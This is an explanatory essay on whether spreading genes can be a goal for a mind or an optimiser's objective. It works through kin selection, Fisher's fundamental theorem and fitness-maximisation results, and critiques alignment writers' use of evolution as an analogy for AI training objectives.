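# Whether spreading genes can be a goal for a mind or an objective for an optimiser

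## The claim that evolution aims minds at spreading genes

Gene propagation is the passing on of genes to later generations. Biologists often describe plants and animals as if this were their purpose, and in the 1970s a group of zoologists and anthropologists extended the description to people. They argued that people's behaviour serves to spread their genes, whatever people think they are pursuing. Writers on artificial intelligence have since adapted the idea. They treat gene propagation as the objective on which evolution "trained" human beings, and human indifference to it as a warning about trained machines. Both groups assume that spreading genes could be a goal for a mind or an objective for an optimiser.

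### Selection, fitness and Hamilton's rule

A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring. Many genes exist in alternative versions, or alleles. In a population of mice living on dark soil, for example, 10 of every 100 copies of a coat-colour gene might be the dark allele and the rest the pale one. Owls see pale mice more easily, so dark mice live longer and leave more young, which tend to inherit the dark allele. In the next generation 12 copies in 100 may be dark, then 14. This is natural selection, which the zoologist Richard Alexander defines in *Evolution, Social Behavior, and Ethics* as the "differential reproduction of genetic alternatives". Success here is measured by an allele's share of all copies of the gene. If the mouse population doubles while the dark allele falls from 12 copies in 100 to 10, the dark allele has done worse than the pale one, although more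 copies of it exist than before.

Fitness is a measure of reproductive success, and its simplest version is the number of offspring an organism can expect to have. Counting only an organism's own offspring leaves a puzzle, though. *Inclusive Fitness* (2015) sorts social behaviour by who gains and who loses. Selfish acts raise the actor's own offspring number, and so do acts that benefit both parties, so it is easy to see how alleles for them spread. Altruism lowers it, and yet many animals help others at a cost to themselves. The biologist William Hamilton solved the puzzle in papers of 1963 and 1964 by counting the effects on relatives as well. On what biologists now know as Hamilton's rule, an allele that makes its bearer help others can spread when

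*rb > c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the proportion of genes the two share through recent common descent. Full siblings have an *r* of 0.5 and first cousins 0.125. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of its own, and its full sister raises three more than she otherwise would. Then *rb* is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than the *c* of 1, so the allele for helping spreads. If the recipient is a first cousin, *rb* is only 0.375 and the allele becomes rarer, because a cousin would have to raise more than eight extra chicks for it to spread.

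The rule comes from counting copies of the helping allele. A chick inherits a given copy of a parent's allele with probability 1/2, so a helper that forgoes one chick loses half a copy on average. If the allele is rare, the sister carries it with probability about 1/2 and, if she does, passes it to each chick with probability 1/2. Her three extra chicks therefore carry about 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 copies on average, which is more than the 0.5 lost.

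Inclusive fitness adds an organism's effect on its own reproduction to its effects on relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. The bird's help changes its inclusive fitness by −1 + 1.5, a gain of 0.5. The sum excludes chicks that the sister would have raised anyway.

### Why a trait evolved and what its bearer wants

*Inclusive Fitness* describes Hamilton's measure as "the quantity that individuals attempt to maximize". Biologists often write this way, usually harmlessly, but Hamilton's rule only identifies which alleles spread. It doesn't require individuals to attempt anything, so it would apply just as well to a plant.

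In 1976 the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins objected to kin selection on the grounds that many societies have no words for fractions, so their members cannot calculate relatedness, and that animals cannot either. Irons and Cronk, in *Two Decades of a New Paradigm*, repeat Richard Dawkins's answer to him. A snail grows a shell in a logarithmic spiral without calculating logarithms, and an outfielder catches a baseball without solving a differential equation. The answer is right, but people who use it sometimes overlook what follows from it. If an organism can act as Hamilton's rule describes without any grasp of relatedness, then its acting that way is no evidence that it grasps relatedness or wants what the rule measures.

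Evolutionary biologists distinguish between ultimate and proximate explanations of a trait. The ultimate explanation is the reproductive advantage that made its alleles spread. The proximate explanation is the machinery at work in the living animal, which in people includes pleasure, fear and affection. For example, ancestors with a taste for sweet and fatty food got more calories when calories were scarce, and left more descendants, but someone who eats ice cream today wants the ice cream. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, uses this example in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* and points out that food has changed while taste buds have not. Similarly, according to Scientific American's *Is the Meaning of Your Life to Make Babies?*, parental joy comes from love of one's own children and not from "some abstract generic idea of gene propagation".

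### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who speaks of "evolution's goal" may be asserting any of these:

- The selection claim: natural selection maximises gene propagation.
- The behaviour claim: organisms behave as if they were maximising it.
- The wanting claim: minds want it, in the sense that they represent gene propagation and choose actions to bring it about.
- The design claim: a designer could set it as an objective, by writing down an objective function (a rule that assigns a number to every outcome) and optimising a system to score well.

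These claims are easy to confuse, and none of them guarantees another. Selection might raise some measure of fitness in every generation and still leave animals that behave badly by that measure as soon as their surroundings change. An animal might behave exactly as a fitness maximiser would but want only food and warmth. An engineer might manage to build a gene-spreading robot even if no animal had ever resembled one.

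The same distinctions arise in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) allows that reproduction may, loosely speaking, count as a "single objective" of the evolutionary process, but denies that it is a primary reinforcer for the organism, meaning something rewarding in itself. The paper thus accepts a version of the selection claim but rejects the wanting claim. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) observes that in AI an engineer supplies the reward function, while accounts of biological learning trace motivation back to evolution. The parallel between evolution and the engineer is natural, but evolution has no written reward function.

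### The case for reproductive interests

Alexander made the most thorough case that human interests are reproductive, at book length in *Darwinism and Human Affairs* (1979) and more briefly in his essay on ethics. He complains that social theorists had long held that people pursue their "own best interests", but either never said what those interests were or named happiness or survival. He argues that happiness is only proximate, since pleasures exist in the forms they do because they contributed to something else. He rejects survival because bodies age and die. An allele that helps its bearer to breed early can spread even if it wears the body out later, so selection produces finite lifetimes, which would make no sense if individuals had evolved to survive. That leaves the reproduction of the genetic material, which Alexander thinks must be the ultimate function because natural selection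 is the only available explanation of why living things have functions at all.

He then describes growing up, gaining power and helping friends who will return the favour as ways of accumulating resources, and helping children and other relatives as a way of distributing them. He sees culture as the cumulative by-product of everyone's "inclusive-fitness-maximizing" behaviour, full of compromises and coalitions, with no single function of its own.

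The obvious objection is that hardly anyone recognises this as a description of their motives. Alexander expects this, and writes that the goals are not conscious and that people have evolved to reject them when asked. He therefore proposes to settle the matter by checking whether people who have not heard the theory's predictions behave as it says, whatever they believe about themselves. This is a fair test of the claim about behaviour, but a much weaker defence of the claim about what people want. It discounts in advance the testimony that would count against that claim, and the remaining evidence is behaviour, which the snail and the outfielder show to be indecisive.

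Alexander also qualifies his slogans. In his notes he concedes that people sometimes act against their inclusive fitness, and expects to explain such acts by the environments in which the traits evolved. He adds that people may have evolved solely to maximise inclusive fitness and still not be bound to do so in every environment, especially one in which they know their own evolutionary history. *The Evolution of Human Behavior* opens with a line from his 1979 book, in which he hopes that people will learn what their genes have been doing and then decide "to what extent we wish to go along". If people can decline to go along, their reproductive "interests" describe what shaped them and may differ from what they want.

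Anthropologists took up the behavioural test. William Irons predicted in 1979 that the cultural goals people really strive for should promote reproductive success, so those who do best by their culture's standards should have the most children. In *Those Who Can Do*, Turke and Betzig (1985) derived this from a broader prediction, that human behaviour will be "designed to promote maximum reproductive success" through descendants and other relatives. They tested it on Ifaluk, an atoll in the Western Carolines with an area of about half a square mile and 446 inhabitants.

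A few men there drew salaries as teachers or health workers, and a few held chiefly rank. Turke and Betzig estimated lifetime fertility by adding up the average number of children that men in each category fathered in each five-year stretch of life. The estimate was 7.99 children for men who drew a salary or once had, 5.35 for all men, and 4.05 for men with neither a salary nor chiefly rank. Nearly all the salaried men found work before or just after they began having children, so they had not got their jobs because they were fathers. The estimate for chiefs was only 3.30, which did not fit the pattern. Turke and Betzig suspected that venereal disease had left some chiefs sterile, and calculated that the estimate rises to 6.0 without the suspected cases. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and there were only seven male chiefs.

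Evidence on kin supports the same conclusion. Irons and Cronk describe Napoleon Chagnon and Paul Bugos's analysis of a filmed axe fight in a Yanomamö village where Chagnon knew everyone's genealogy. Men who fought side by side were more closely related to one another than the village average, and less closely related to their opponents. Susan Essock-Vitale and Michael McGuire used studies of fifteen societies to run thirty tests of predictions about kinship, reciprocity and altruism, and twenty-seven of the tests confirmed the predictions. *Food Sharing on Ifaluk* applies Hamilton's inequality directly to gifts of food. It explicitly assumes that close kin were available to help throughout human evolution, that food contributes to recipients' fitness or did so in the past, and that unmeasured costs and benefits roughly average out.

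These results are hard to reconcile with the view that natural selection has had no influence on human social life, but they support only a weak form of the behaviour claim. Turke and Betzig predicted that behaviour would maximise reproductive success, but tested only whether wealth correlated with number of children. Richer men on Ifaluk did have more children than poorer men, but the data don't show whether any of them could have had more by living differently, and they don't include grandchildren. Two decades later, Irons and Cronk restated the school's expectation: social behaviour would reflect strategies that enhance inclusive fitness in environments like those of past human evolution. This version is easier to defend and no longer mentions a maximum.

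Turke and Betzig's closing pages go the other way. There Turke and Betzig write that Darwinian theory predicts that people "strive to maximize genetic representation in future generations". Striving belongs to the wanting claim, and a table of births cannot establish it. Their paper opens with an Ifaluk man who tells the anthropologist that most of them spend their time "trying to make babies". He may well have meant it, but babies are not allele shares. (Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, and Tooby and Cosmides, in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Generation of Culture, Part I*, objected more broadly that such studies bypass the design of the mind.)

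### The half that alignment writers kept

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Writers in the field describe inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) as the quantity that evolution optimised, often without defining it further. They still hold that selection for IGF produced human minds, but they reverse Alexander's conclusion about people and say that those minds do not want IGF. Yudkowsky observes in *Thou Art Godshatter* that no human being had the concept of IGF before the twentieth century.

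In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares asks whether you would let someone replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that did the same work for your reproduction more efficiently, whether you would agree to die now so that something made of your atoms could spread your genes as much as those atoms allow, and whether nearly everything you valued in your children would be gone if they moved to silicon and left their genomes behind. A real fitness maximiser would say yes to each, but most people would say no. Their answers are better evidence of what people want than fertility tables are, because the questions separate the genes from the things that usually accompany them. Alexander could still reply that people deceive themselves, though he would have to explain why the deception persists when the question is explicit and the stakes are imaginary.

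The comparison with machines also brings in the design claim. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* quotes a typical passage in which "inclusive reproductive fitness" is the "outer loss function" for humans. A loss function is the number that a training procedure works to reduce. A defender of the analogy, replying to *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, concedes that "IGF is the objective" is "somewhat sloppy shorthand" but holds that the lesson for AI survives. Soares, who also uses the analogy, grants that evolution is not coherent enough to want anything. An engineer's loss function is a formula that a computer evaluates, and no one has produced the formula for IGF that the comparison needs.

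### Three objections

The instruction to spread one's genes does not specify a time for counting copies, and the act that leaves the most copies of an allele after one generation may leave fewer than another act would after fifty. This would weaken the wanting claim and the design claim, because a goal or objective that cannot rank two acts gives no direction. It weakens the selection claim only if that claim is about a long-run total, because allele shares can change from one generation to the next without a set time for counting. The behaviour claim also needs a count, but a researcher can choose one and state it, as Turke and Betzig did with births.

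Which acts will spread an allele depends on environments, rivals and accidents that nobody can foresee. This unpredictability most weakens the claim that minds want to spread genes, because a mind with that goal might have no way to tell which action served it. It also weakens the claim that behaviour spreads genes, wherever conditions differ from those in which the behaviour evolved. Selection does not depend on prediction, because it sorts alleles by results that have already happened.

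Nobody can write gene propagation as a measurable objective function, meaning a rule that assigns a number to each outcome and that a learner could compute from what it observes. This counts directly against the design claim, and also against the wanting claim if a brain would need such a signal to acquire the goal. It may count against the selection claim as well. A comment on *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* points out that the history of evolution so far fits infinitely many reward functions, which would give completely different scores to a future in which people abandoned DNA, so anyone who says that selection maximises gene propagation still has to specify which function they mean.

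## What would be counted, and whether natural selection maximises it

An instruction to spread one's genes could refer to the number of copies in existence, their share of the gene pool (all the gene copies in a population), the number of one's offspring, inclusive fitness, or the survival of the species. These measures give different results in many cases, but people who speak of inclusive genetic fitness rarely choose among them, perhaps because a parent who raises ten healthy children scores well on nearly all of them.

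The bird that gave up one chick so that her sister could raise three more had fewer offspring but greater inclusive fitness. We also can't predict much about an allele's future from offspring number until we know how its rivals are doing. An allele whose carriers leave two offspring each becomes more common if carriers of the other version leave one, and rarer if they leave three.

A person who wanted to maximise the number of copies of her genes would have reason to act very differently from one who wanted to maximise their share in the population. Any two human genomes are about 99.9 per cent identical, so a stranger's child carries almost as many copies of a woman's DNA as her own child does. If she wanted more copies, she would have little reason to prefer having a child herself to paying for someone else to have one. If she wanted a larger share, only the few places where people's genomes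 differ would matter to her, because a version that everybody carries already has a share of 100 per cent.

### An allele that spreads until its population dies out

Suppose a species reproduces asexually, so that offspring inherit all their parent's alleles, and each generation dies after reproducing. Let *p* be the share of the population that carries an allele A. Each carrier leaves 1.6 − 0.8*p* offspring and each non-carrier leaves 1.5 − 0.8*p*. For instance, A might help its carriers feed a little better but also make them foul the water that everyone drinks. Carriers always leave 0.1 more offspring than non-carriers, but both leave fewer as A becomes more common.

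The average parent leaves 1.5 − 0.7*p* offspring, so the share of carriers in the next generation is

*p′* = *p*(1.6 − 0.8*p*) / (1.5 − 0.7*p*)

which is larger than *p* as long as both kinds exist. While A is rare, the population grows by almost half in each generation. Growth stops when carriers reach about 71 per cent, and from then on the population shrinks while A goes on gaining share. Take a population of a million in which 90 per cent carry A. Its 900,000 carriers leave 0.88 offspring each, which makes 792,000, and its 100,000 non-carriers leave 0.78 each, which makes 78,000. A now has 91 per cent of the population and 108,000 fewer copies than before. Once everyone carries A, each parent leaves 0.8 offspring, and a population of a million dwindles to a single survivor in about 62 generations. A mutant without A could not rescue it, because that mutant would leave only 0.7.

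| What is counted | What happens as A spreads |
|---|---|
| A's share of the gene pool | Rises in every generation, towards 100 per cent |
| Copies of A | Rise until 75 per cent of the population carries it, then fall to zero |
| Offspring of the average parent | Fall from 1.5 to 0.8 |
| Inclusive fitness of a carrier | Stays above a non-carrier's, because close relatives bear only a tiny part of the harm |
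| Survival of the population | Ends |

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, a LessWrong post by jacob_cannell, prompted an argument of this kind. Cannell takes evolution's utility function, or objective, to be something like the number of copies of the genes that define human beings. Humans score more than 10,000 times as high on that count as a typical great ape species, and Cannell infers that evolution succeeded in aligning human brains with its objective. A commenter objected that evolution only promotes genes that increase their relative frequency, and that people plainly fail to maximise the relative frequency of theirs. Someone else replied that an allele could cut a population from a million to ten and still get a perfect score on that measure if all ten carried it, although people would commonly understand this as a failure of evolution.

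A commenter called TekhneMakre, arguing against Cannell, imagined two genes. One, of which allele A is a numerical example, makes its carriers reproduce slightly more, but every copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. The other makes its carriers reproduce slightly less but helps the whole species reproduce more. The harmful gene takes over, whether or not the species survives, and the helpful gene disappears. If natural selection increased the total number of copies, the helpful gene should win. TekhneMakre adds that the case depends on a niche with fixed capacity, since selection comes closer to increasing the count in an expanding population. This seems to concede too much. Allele A gains share even while its population grows by almost half each generation, and expansion only means that the number of copies happens to rise too.

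Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups. Populations are divided geographically, so when a gene ruins its own group and disappears with it, neighbouring groups that lack the gene can survive. Cannell points to the defences that organisms have against transposons and retroviruses, which copy themselves at their host's expense. This is possible, but groups would have to die out and be replaced by their neighbours fast enough to outweigh A's spread within each group. In the example, A takes a little over a hundred generations to go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent. TekhneMakre thinks that the vast majority of selection happens within species, and nobody in the exchange offered a measurement.

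The critics are right that natural selection promotes a gene version's share within a population. But share can't measure the success of a species, as Cannell wanted, because the shares of all the versions of a gene add up to 100 per cent whether there are eight billion people or eight. Cannell calls disputes about the exact definition irrelevant, on the grounds that humans do well on any reasonable one. Humans do well on a head count, but cattle surpass them on total body mass, which another commenter suggested as a measure of success.

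### Genes that spread at each other's expense

Sexual reproduction can also create conflict between genes in the same body. A parent has two copies of most genes, and each offspring inherits one of them, with a probability of 1/2 for each copy. A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that passes to more than half of the offspring. Suppose an animal normally leaves ten offspring, while an animal with one copy of a drive leaves only eight but passes the drive to 90 per cent of them. An ordinary gene copy in an ordinary animal reaches five offspring on average. The drive reaches 7.2, so it spreads while it is rare, even though its bearers have fewer offspring.

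The drive reduces the spread of other genes in the same body. The version it displaces is passed to an average of 0.8 offspring. A gene copy on a different chromosome is passed to four instead of five, so a mutation there that disabled the drive, and with it the harm, would also spread. A commenter on Cannell's post expects such suppressors to evolve for this reason.

Biologists often describe the situation as a conflict of interests, and the phrase is harmless if "interest" means only what would make a gene more common. But the conflict makes the goal of spreading *its genes* ambiguous for an animal. An animal with a drive on one chromosome would have to choose between helping the drive, which is one of its genes, and suppressing it for the benefit of the rest. Even without drives, the few genes in the mitochondria pass only from mothers to children, so sons don't pass them on. Most genes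 in most bodies do follow the same rules of inheritance, so one number per organism, such as inclusive fitness, can usually represent them all.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

The best-known reason for thinking that selection maximises something is a theorem that the geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930 as the "fundamental theorem of natural selection". Fisher equated the rate at which a population's fitness increases with its genetic variance in fitness. For a population with separate generations, the theorem is

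change in mean fitness due to selection = *σ²* / *w*

Here *w* is the mean number of offspring, and *σ²* is the additive genetic variance, the part of the variation in offspring number that one can predict by adding up a separate effect for each allele. Because a variance cannot be negative, it seems that natural selection can never lower mean fitness.

Allele A shows that this cannot be right as it stands. When half the population carries A, carriers leave 1.2 offspring and non-carriers 1.1, so the mean is 1.15 and the variance is 0.05², or 0.0025. By the theorem, the mean should rise by 0.0025/1.15, or about 0.002. Instead, it falls by 0.015, to about 1.135, when the share of carriers rises to 52.2 per cent.

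Both figures are correct, because the theorem concerns only part of the change. It gives the change in mean fitness that would follow if the alleles' shares changed but each allele's effect stayed the same. The share of A rises by 0.022, and carriers leave 0.1 more offspring than non-carriers. Multiplying these gives the increase of 0.002. The remaining change, a fall of about 0.017, comes from the harm that the additional carriers do to everyone, and Fisher counted effects of that kind as part of the environment. He explained this so poorly that for four decades most geneticists thought he meant the total change. They dismissed the theorem because they could build models in which mean fitness falls. George Price worked out in 1972 that Fisher meant only the partial change.

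The dispute since then has been about whether the partial change should be called the change due to natural selection. Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, argues that it should, and gives a good example. Three genotypes make up 20, 40 and 40 per cent of a population and leave 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 offspring. Mean fitness rises by 0.007 in the first generation if the organisms mate at random, and by 0.022 if each fertilises itself. Selection cannot account for the difference, because the offspring numbers are the same in both cases. The difference comes from how the alleles pair up in the young. The partial change given by the theorem is 0.011 in both cases. Grafen also considers a population whose size never changes, so that its mean fitness is constant by definition even though selection may be transforming it.

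The philosopher Birch takes the other side in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. The partial change would be the change due to selection only if selection had no influence on the part left out. It often does, because an allele's effect can depend on how common it and other alleles are. Restricting the theorem to selection in a constant genetic environment would not rescue it in these cases, because selection changes how common alleles are, and so alters the genetic environment, whenever it acts.

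Allele A seems to support Birch's view. Selection alone made A common, so it would be odd to attribute the extra 0.1 offspring per carrier to selection but the fouled water to the environment. Grafen would answer that selection works without foresight, so its effect has to be measured by the fitnesses at the moment it acts. Price had complained that the theorem relies on a "shifting standard" of fitness and had hoped for a version with a fixed one. Grafen accepts that the standard shifts and replies that no fixed one exists, since the arrival of a new competitor or a mutation in a pathogen changes what counts as good design. This defends the theorem well enough, but it gives little support to the claim that selection maximises gene propagation, because a process that always improves by the current standard, while each step changes that standard, need not reach a high level of propagation.

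### Whether organisms end up doing the best they can

Claims about maximisation can concern the average of a population or each organism in it, and they can describe where a population comes to rest or which way it moves. Birch combines these into four separate claims:

| | Where the population comes to rest | Which way selection moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | At a maximum of mean fitness | Towards greater mean fitness |
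| Each organism's fitness | Where every organism has the fittest form available to it | Towards that state |

The claims about mean fitness hold in a simple model with one gene, random mating, and survival rates that don't depend on how common each genotype is. The claims can fail if any of these assumptions is relaxed. In 1964 Patrick Moran constructed a model with two genes in which mean fitness declines and the population settles far from any peak in mean fitness. Such results arise largely because sex creates new combinations of genes. An allele that did well in the parent's combination may do badly in the child's, and selection acts on the parents before the new combinations exist.

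When fitness depends on what others do, mean fitness can fall for a simpler reason. In the hawk-dove game, animals compete for a resource. Hawks fight for it, while doves share it with other doves and yield it to hawks. In Grafen's version, each animal has a baseline of five offspring. The resource adds 2.5, and losing a fight subtracts five. If every animal plays dove, each has 6.25 offspring. A lone hawk among them has 7.5, so hawks spread until they make up half the population, and by then each animal has about 5.6. Every animal is worse off than when all were doves, but none could do better by switching, given what the others are doing. The claims about individual organisms are attractive because they allow for populations like this, in which everyone does the best they can and the result is bad for all.

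Genetics also poses a problem for these claims. People with one copy of the sickle-cell allele have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies have sickle-cell anaemia. In malarial regions both alleles persist, because parents with one copy of each keep having some children with the disease and some without the protection. The population is stable, although many of its members do not have the fittest combination of alleles.

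The most ambitious attempt to prove something like the claims about individuals is Alan Grafen's Formal Darwinism, a project he began around 1999. It starts from an equation of Price's for how an allele's share changes from one generation to the next:

Δ*p* = Cov(*w*, *p*) / mean *w*

Here *w* is the number of offspring an organism has, and *p* is the proportion of its copies of a gene that are the allele in question. The covariance is positive if organisms with more of the allele tend to have more offspring, and in that case the allele spreads. Grafen then describes an organism much as an economist describes a consumer, with a set of feasible options and a quantity, expected relative fitness, that depends on the option it has. He proved four links between the two descriptions:

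- If every organism has the best feasible option, selection has no differences to act on, and no feasible newcomer would spread.
- If all organisms fall short by the same amount, selection still has no differences to act on, but a better newcomer would spread.
- If organisms differ in fitness, the share of every allele changes according to its covariance with fitness.
- If selection has no differences to act on and no feasible newcomer would spread, every organism has the best feasible option.

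The proofs assume no mutation, fair inheritance (which excludes gene drives), that all organisms face the same problem, and that an organism's success does not depend on what others do. In 2006 Grafen extended them to social behaviour by replacing offspring number with inclusive fitness, but the extended proofs still did not cover cases where an option's value depends on how many others take it.

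Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they establish any of his four claims. The sickle-cell population is stable even though selection still has fitness differences to act on. A population can also be unstable when selection has no differences to act on. If everyone has exactly one copy of the sickle-cell allele, all are as fit as they can be, but half of the next generation will have two copies or none. Grafen himself has drawn attention to such cases and concedes that they may "call into question the meaning and value of the links". The links for changing populations don't guarantee progress either, because they hold even if types replace one another for ever without getting closer to an optimum.

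Peter Hammerstein has tried to save the claim about where populations come to rest by considering a longer timescale. He compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops, determined by genetic details, before it reaches a final one. For example, a mutation might arise that protects against malaria with no risk of anaemia, and the population would then leave its temporary stop. This could well happen in particular cases, but it requires the right mutations and an environment that stays the same until they arise. Birch points out that no theorem can guarantee these conditions, since they depend on the history of the particular trait.

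### The conditions under which a quantity reaches its maximum

Natural selection does maximise something in some populations. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) conclude in *When does evolution optimize?* that a pure optimisation approach works only if the feedback between organisms and their environment is particularly simple. This feedback arises because organisms alter their surroundings as they multiply, by crowding for example, and the altered surroundings affect which type does best.

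Natural selection can maximise different quantities in the same animals, depending on which ages crowding kills. Suppose that fast breeders have two young at the age of one and then die, while slow breeders have three young at the age of two and then die. If crowding kills animals of every age at the same yearly rate, then once fast breeders have filled the habitat, half of all animals survive each year, because 2 × 1/2 = 1 keeps their numbers steady. A slow breeder has to survive two such years, so it leaves 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 young on average, and its line dies out. If crowding kills only newborns, the fast breeders fill the habitat when half of their young survive, but a slow breeder there leaves 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 surviving young on average, and its descendants take over. Selection maximises the rate of population growth, usually written *r*, in the first case and lifetime offspring number, or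 *R*₀, in the second.

Rohr and Loeuille (2022) credit Sido Mylius and Odo Diekmann with first showing, in 1995, that selection can maximise either quantity depending on how crowding acts. They add that evolution rarely optimises anything at the scale of populations or ecosystems. Sometimes there is no quantity that selection could be maximising, even in principle. Some bacteria make both a toxin that kills ordinary bacteria and an antidote to it. Once these toxin-makers are everywhere, bacteria that make only the antidote do better, because they don't use resources making the toxin. When the toxin has gone, ordinary bacteria do better still, because they make neither, and then toxin-makers have the advantage again. If selection maximised some score, each type would have to score higher than the one it replaced, which is impossible when the replacements form a cycle.

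Hamilton's rule treats the benefit *b* of an act as a fixed number, but the value of one animal's help can depend on whether another helps too, as when two helpers drive off a predator that neither could drive off alone. Lehmann and Rousset (2019), in *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?*, find that one cannot in general treat individuals as independent maximisers of their own inclusive fitness. Under weak selection, where alternative alleles make little difference to fitness, the complications become negligible, and individuals appear to maximise their inclusive fitness, provided that everyone else is doing the same. Lehmann and Rousset call this result a first-order approximation. Roughly speaking, if an allele changes its carriers' success by 1 per cent, the extra effect of two carriers meeting is of the order of 1 per cent of 1 per cent, which is small enough to ignore.

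In the published version of the paper, Lehmann and Rousset (2020) also say that selection maximises invasion fitness over long periods. Invasion fitness is the growth rate of a mutant allele while it is rare in a large population. A population is adapted in this sense when no mutation that could arise would spread. This is a legitimate sense of maximisation, but invasion fitness is a property of a hypothetical mutant, and its value depends on the population the mutant enters. Allele A can invade a population that lacks it, and nothing that lacks A can invade a population in which everyone carries it. A population in which everyone carries A is therefore adapted in this sense, even though it is dying out.

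These results support using inclusive fitness as a working approximation. A biologist who wants to know how many eggs a bird should lay, or when it should help its sister, can assume the bird maximises its inclusive fitness and then check whether the prediction holds. Birch also suggests that if a trait turns out to be close to the best available, the special conditions that produce maximisation probably held while it evolved. Treating the whole of human evolution as the optimisation of one number is much harder to justify, because it would require weak selection and simple feedback throughout, in a species that kept changing its own surroundings.

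### Whether fitness is the target or the gauge

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, has a different objection, which would apply even if fitness always rose. He argues that the real target is the trait, and that fitness measures how strongly selection favours it. He imagines breeding moths for a light colour. A single gene has a light allele and a dark one, and among 100 moths, 36 have two light alleles, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark ones. All of the first group look light enough to him, as do three quarters of the second and half of the third, so he lets these 80 moths breed. Each contributes 100 eggs or sperm to the next generation.

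| | Light allele | Dark allele |
|---|---|---|
| Copies before | 120 | 80 |
| Copies passed on | 5,400 | 2,600 |
| Fitness (copies passed on per original copy) | 45 | 32.5 |
| Share before | 60 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Share after | 67.5 per cent | 32.5 per cent |

Sotala thinks it would be strange to describe him as optimising his moths for fitness. He was optimising for lightness, and the figures of 45 and 32.5 only measure how much he favoured it. Whatever a breeder selects will have the highest fitness by definition. The equations stay the same if birds do the selecting, so he concludes that natural selection has no single target either. When soot blackened the trees in industrial England, peppered moths evolved from light to dark, and when the air cleared they evolved back. On Sotala's account, selection favoured dark colouring and later light colouring, and describing both as selection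 for "fitness" hides the change.

The commenter who conceded that "IGF is the objective" is sloppy shorthand disputes this step. Dark moths become more common when they survive and reproduce better, and light moths when they do, so the traits are not arbitrary. The order of causes also differs. The breeder picks a colour, and his choice determines which moths are fit, whereas in the woods the state of the bark determines which moths are fit, and therefore which colour becomes common.

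If light moths were nearly sterile, Sotala would still choose them in the shed, and his project would suffer. In the woods, the population would turn dark whatever the trees looked like. Selection in the shed therefore always favours the same colour, while selection in the woods always favours whichever moths have the reproductive advantage. Sotala's equations are the same in both cases because they start from which moths breed, however that was determined. Calling the dark moths fitter is still informative, since a naturalist could look at the sooty bark and predict their success before counting any young.

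Another commenter expresses the constant target as one long conditional trait: long fur if the climate is cold, short fur if it is warm, and so on for every circumstance. Selection would favour that trait everywhere. But no genome could hold the whole list, and parts that go unused for long enough decay, so animals end up with only the parts that applied to the circumstances their ancestors happened to face.

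The commenter who defends the shorthand also compares evolution to the Go program AlphaGo. In training, a tactic might earn rewards against weak opponents until they learn to defend against it, but the objective is always to win. Sotala thinks the bacteria are different because they are first selected to make a toxin and later selected not to, which seems to him more like rewarding AlphaGo for winning and then for losing. The commenter's reply succeeds on this point, because the bacteria face the same criterion throughout, which is whether they outgrow their neighbours. Making the toxin is a tactic that works against some neighbours and fails against others.

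The constant criterion still does not provide a quantity that selection maximises, because it only compares an allele with whatever rivals are present. Passing it repeatedly need not produce any cumulative gain. Allele A passes it in every generation until its population is extinct. A Go program that trains against equally strong copies of itself also keeps winning about half its games, however good it becomes. Unlike alleles, though, the program has rules that determine when a game is over and who has won.

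The criterion also leaves open what has to be passed on. In a comment on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, the AI researcher Alex Turner asks whether IGF has to involve genomes, or whether any information pattern of the right kind would count, written in DNA or in binary. In ancestral populations, whatever passed on the pattern also passed on the DNA, so the history of selection is consistent with both criteria. Turner notes that many objectives people ascribe to a training process have the same problem.

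Whether to count DNA or pattern is a narrower problem than whether to count copies or shares. Copies and shares have diverged whenever a gene spread at its population's expense, so biologists can observe which of them selection follows. DNA and pattern have diverged only in thought experiments, such as those about children who move to another substrate. Selection acts on whatever is actually reproducing, so it has worked without any rule about which of the two counts. Anyone who wanted to write the objective down for a machine would have to invent that rule.

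## How far ahead the counting would run

A person who wanted to spread her genes would have to pick a date for counting the copies, because she must choose a plan now, and the plan that is ahead after one generation may be behind after the next. Natural selection works without such a date. In each generation some carriers of an allele die young and others breed, which changes the allele's share, and the next generation starts from the new share.

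Suppose a farmer is deciding how many children to have. Under plan N she has four, who inherit plots too small to support large families, though some of their children move to a town that later prospers. Under plan Q she has two, who inherit enough land to raise three children each, but those six grandchildren have to divide the land and have only enough children to replace themselves.

| | Children | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren |
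|---|---|---|---|
| Plan N | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Plan Q | 2 | 6 | 6 |

She should choose N if she counts children, Q if she counts grandchildren, and N again if she counts great-grandchildren. Counting people or genes gives the same answer, because everyone in a given generation carries the same expected fraction of her genome. She could add the generations together, which puts N ahead by 16 to 14, but then she has to decide when to stop adding. If the next generation had five members under N and ten under Q, including it would put Q ahead by 24 to 21.

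Selection could act on the same families without any counting to establish which plan had spread more genes. If some alleles inclined people towards N and others towards Q, each generation's births would change the shares of those alleles.

Even so, a person can often rank two acts without choosing a date at which to count descendants. Someone who raises ten healthy children will probably have more descendants at every later date than someone who has none. The date matters when having more descendants now means having fewer later, which is common because parents have to divide what they own among their children.

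### From one generation to a hundred million years

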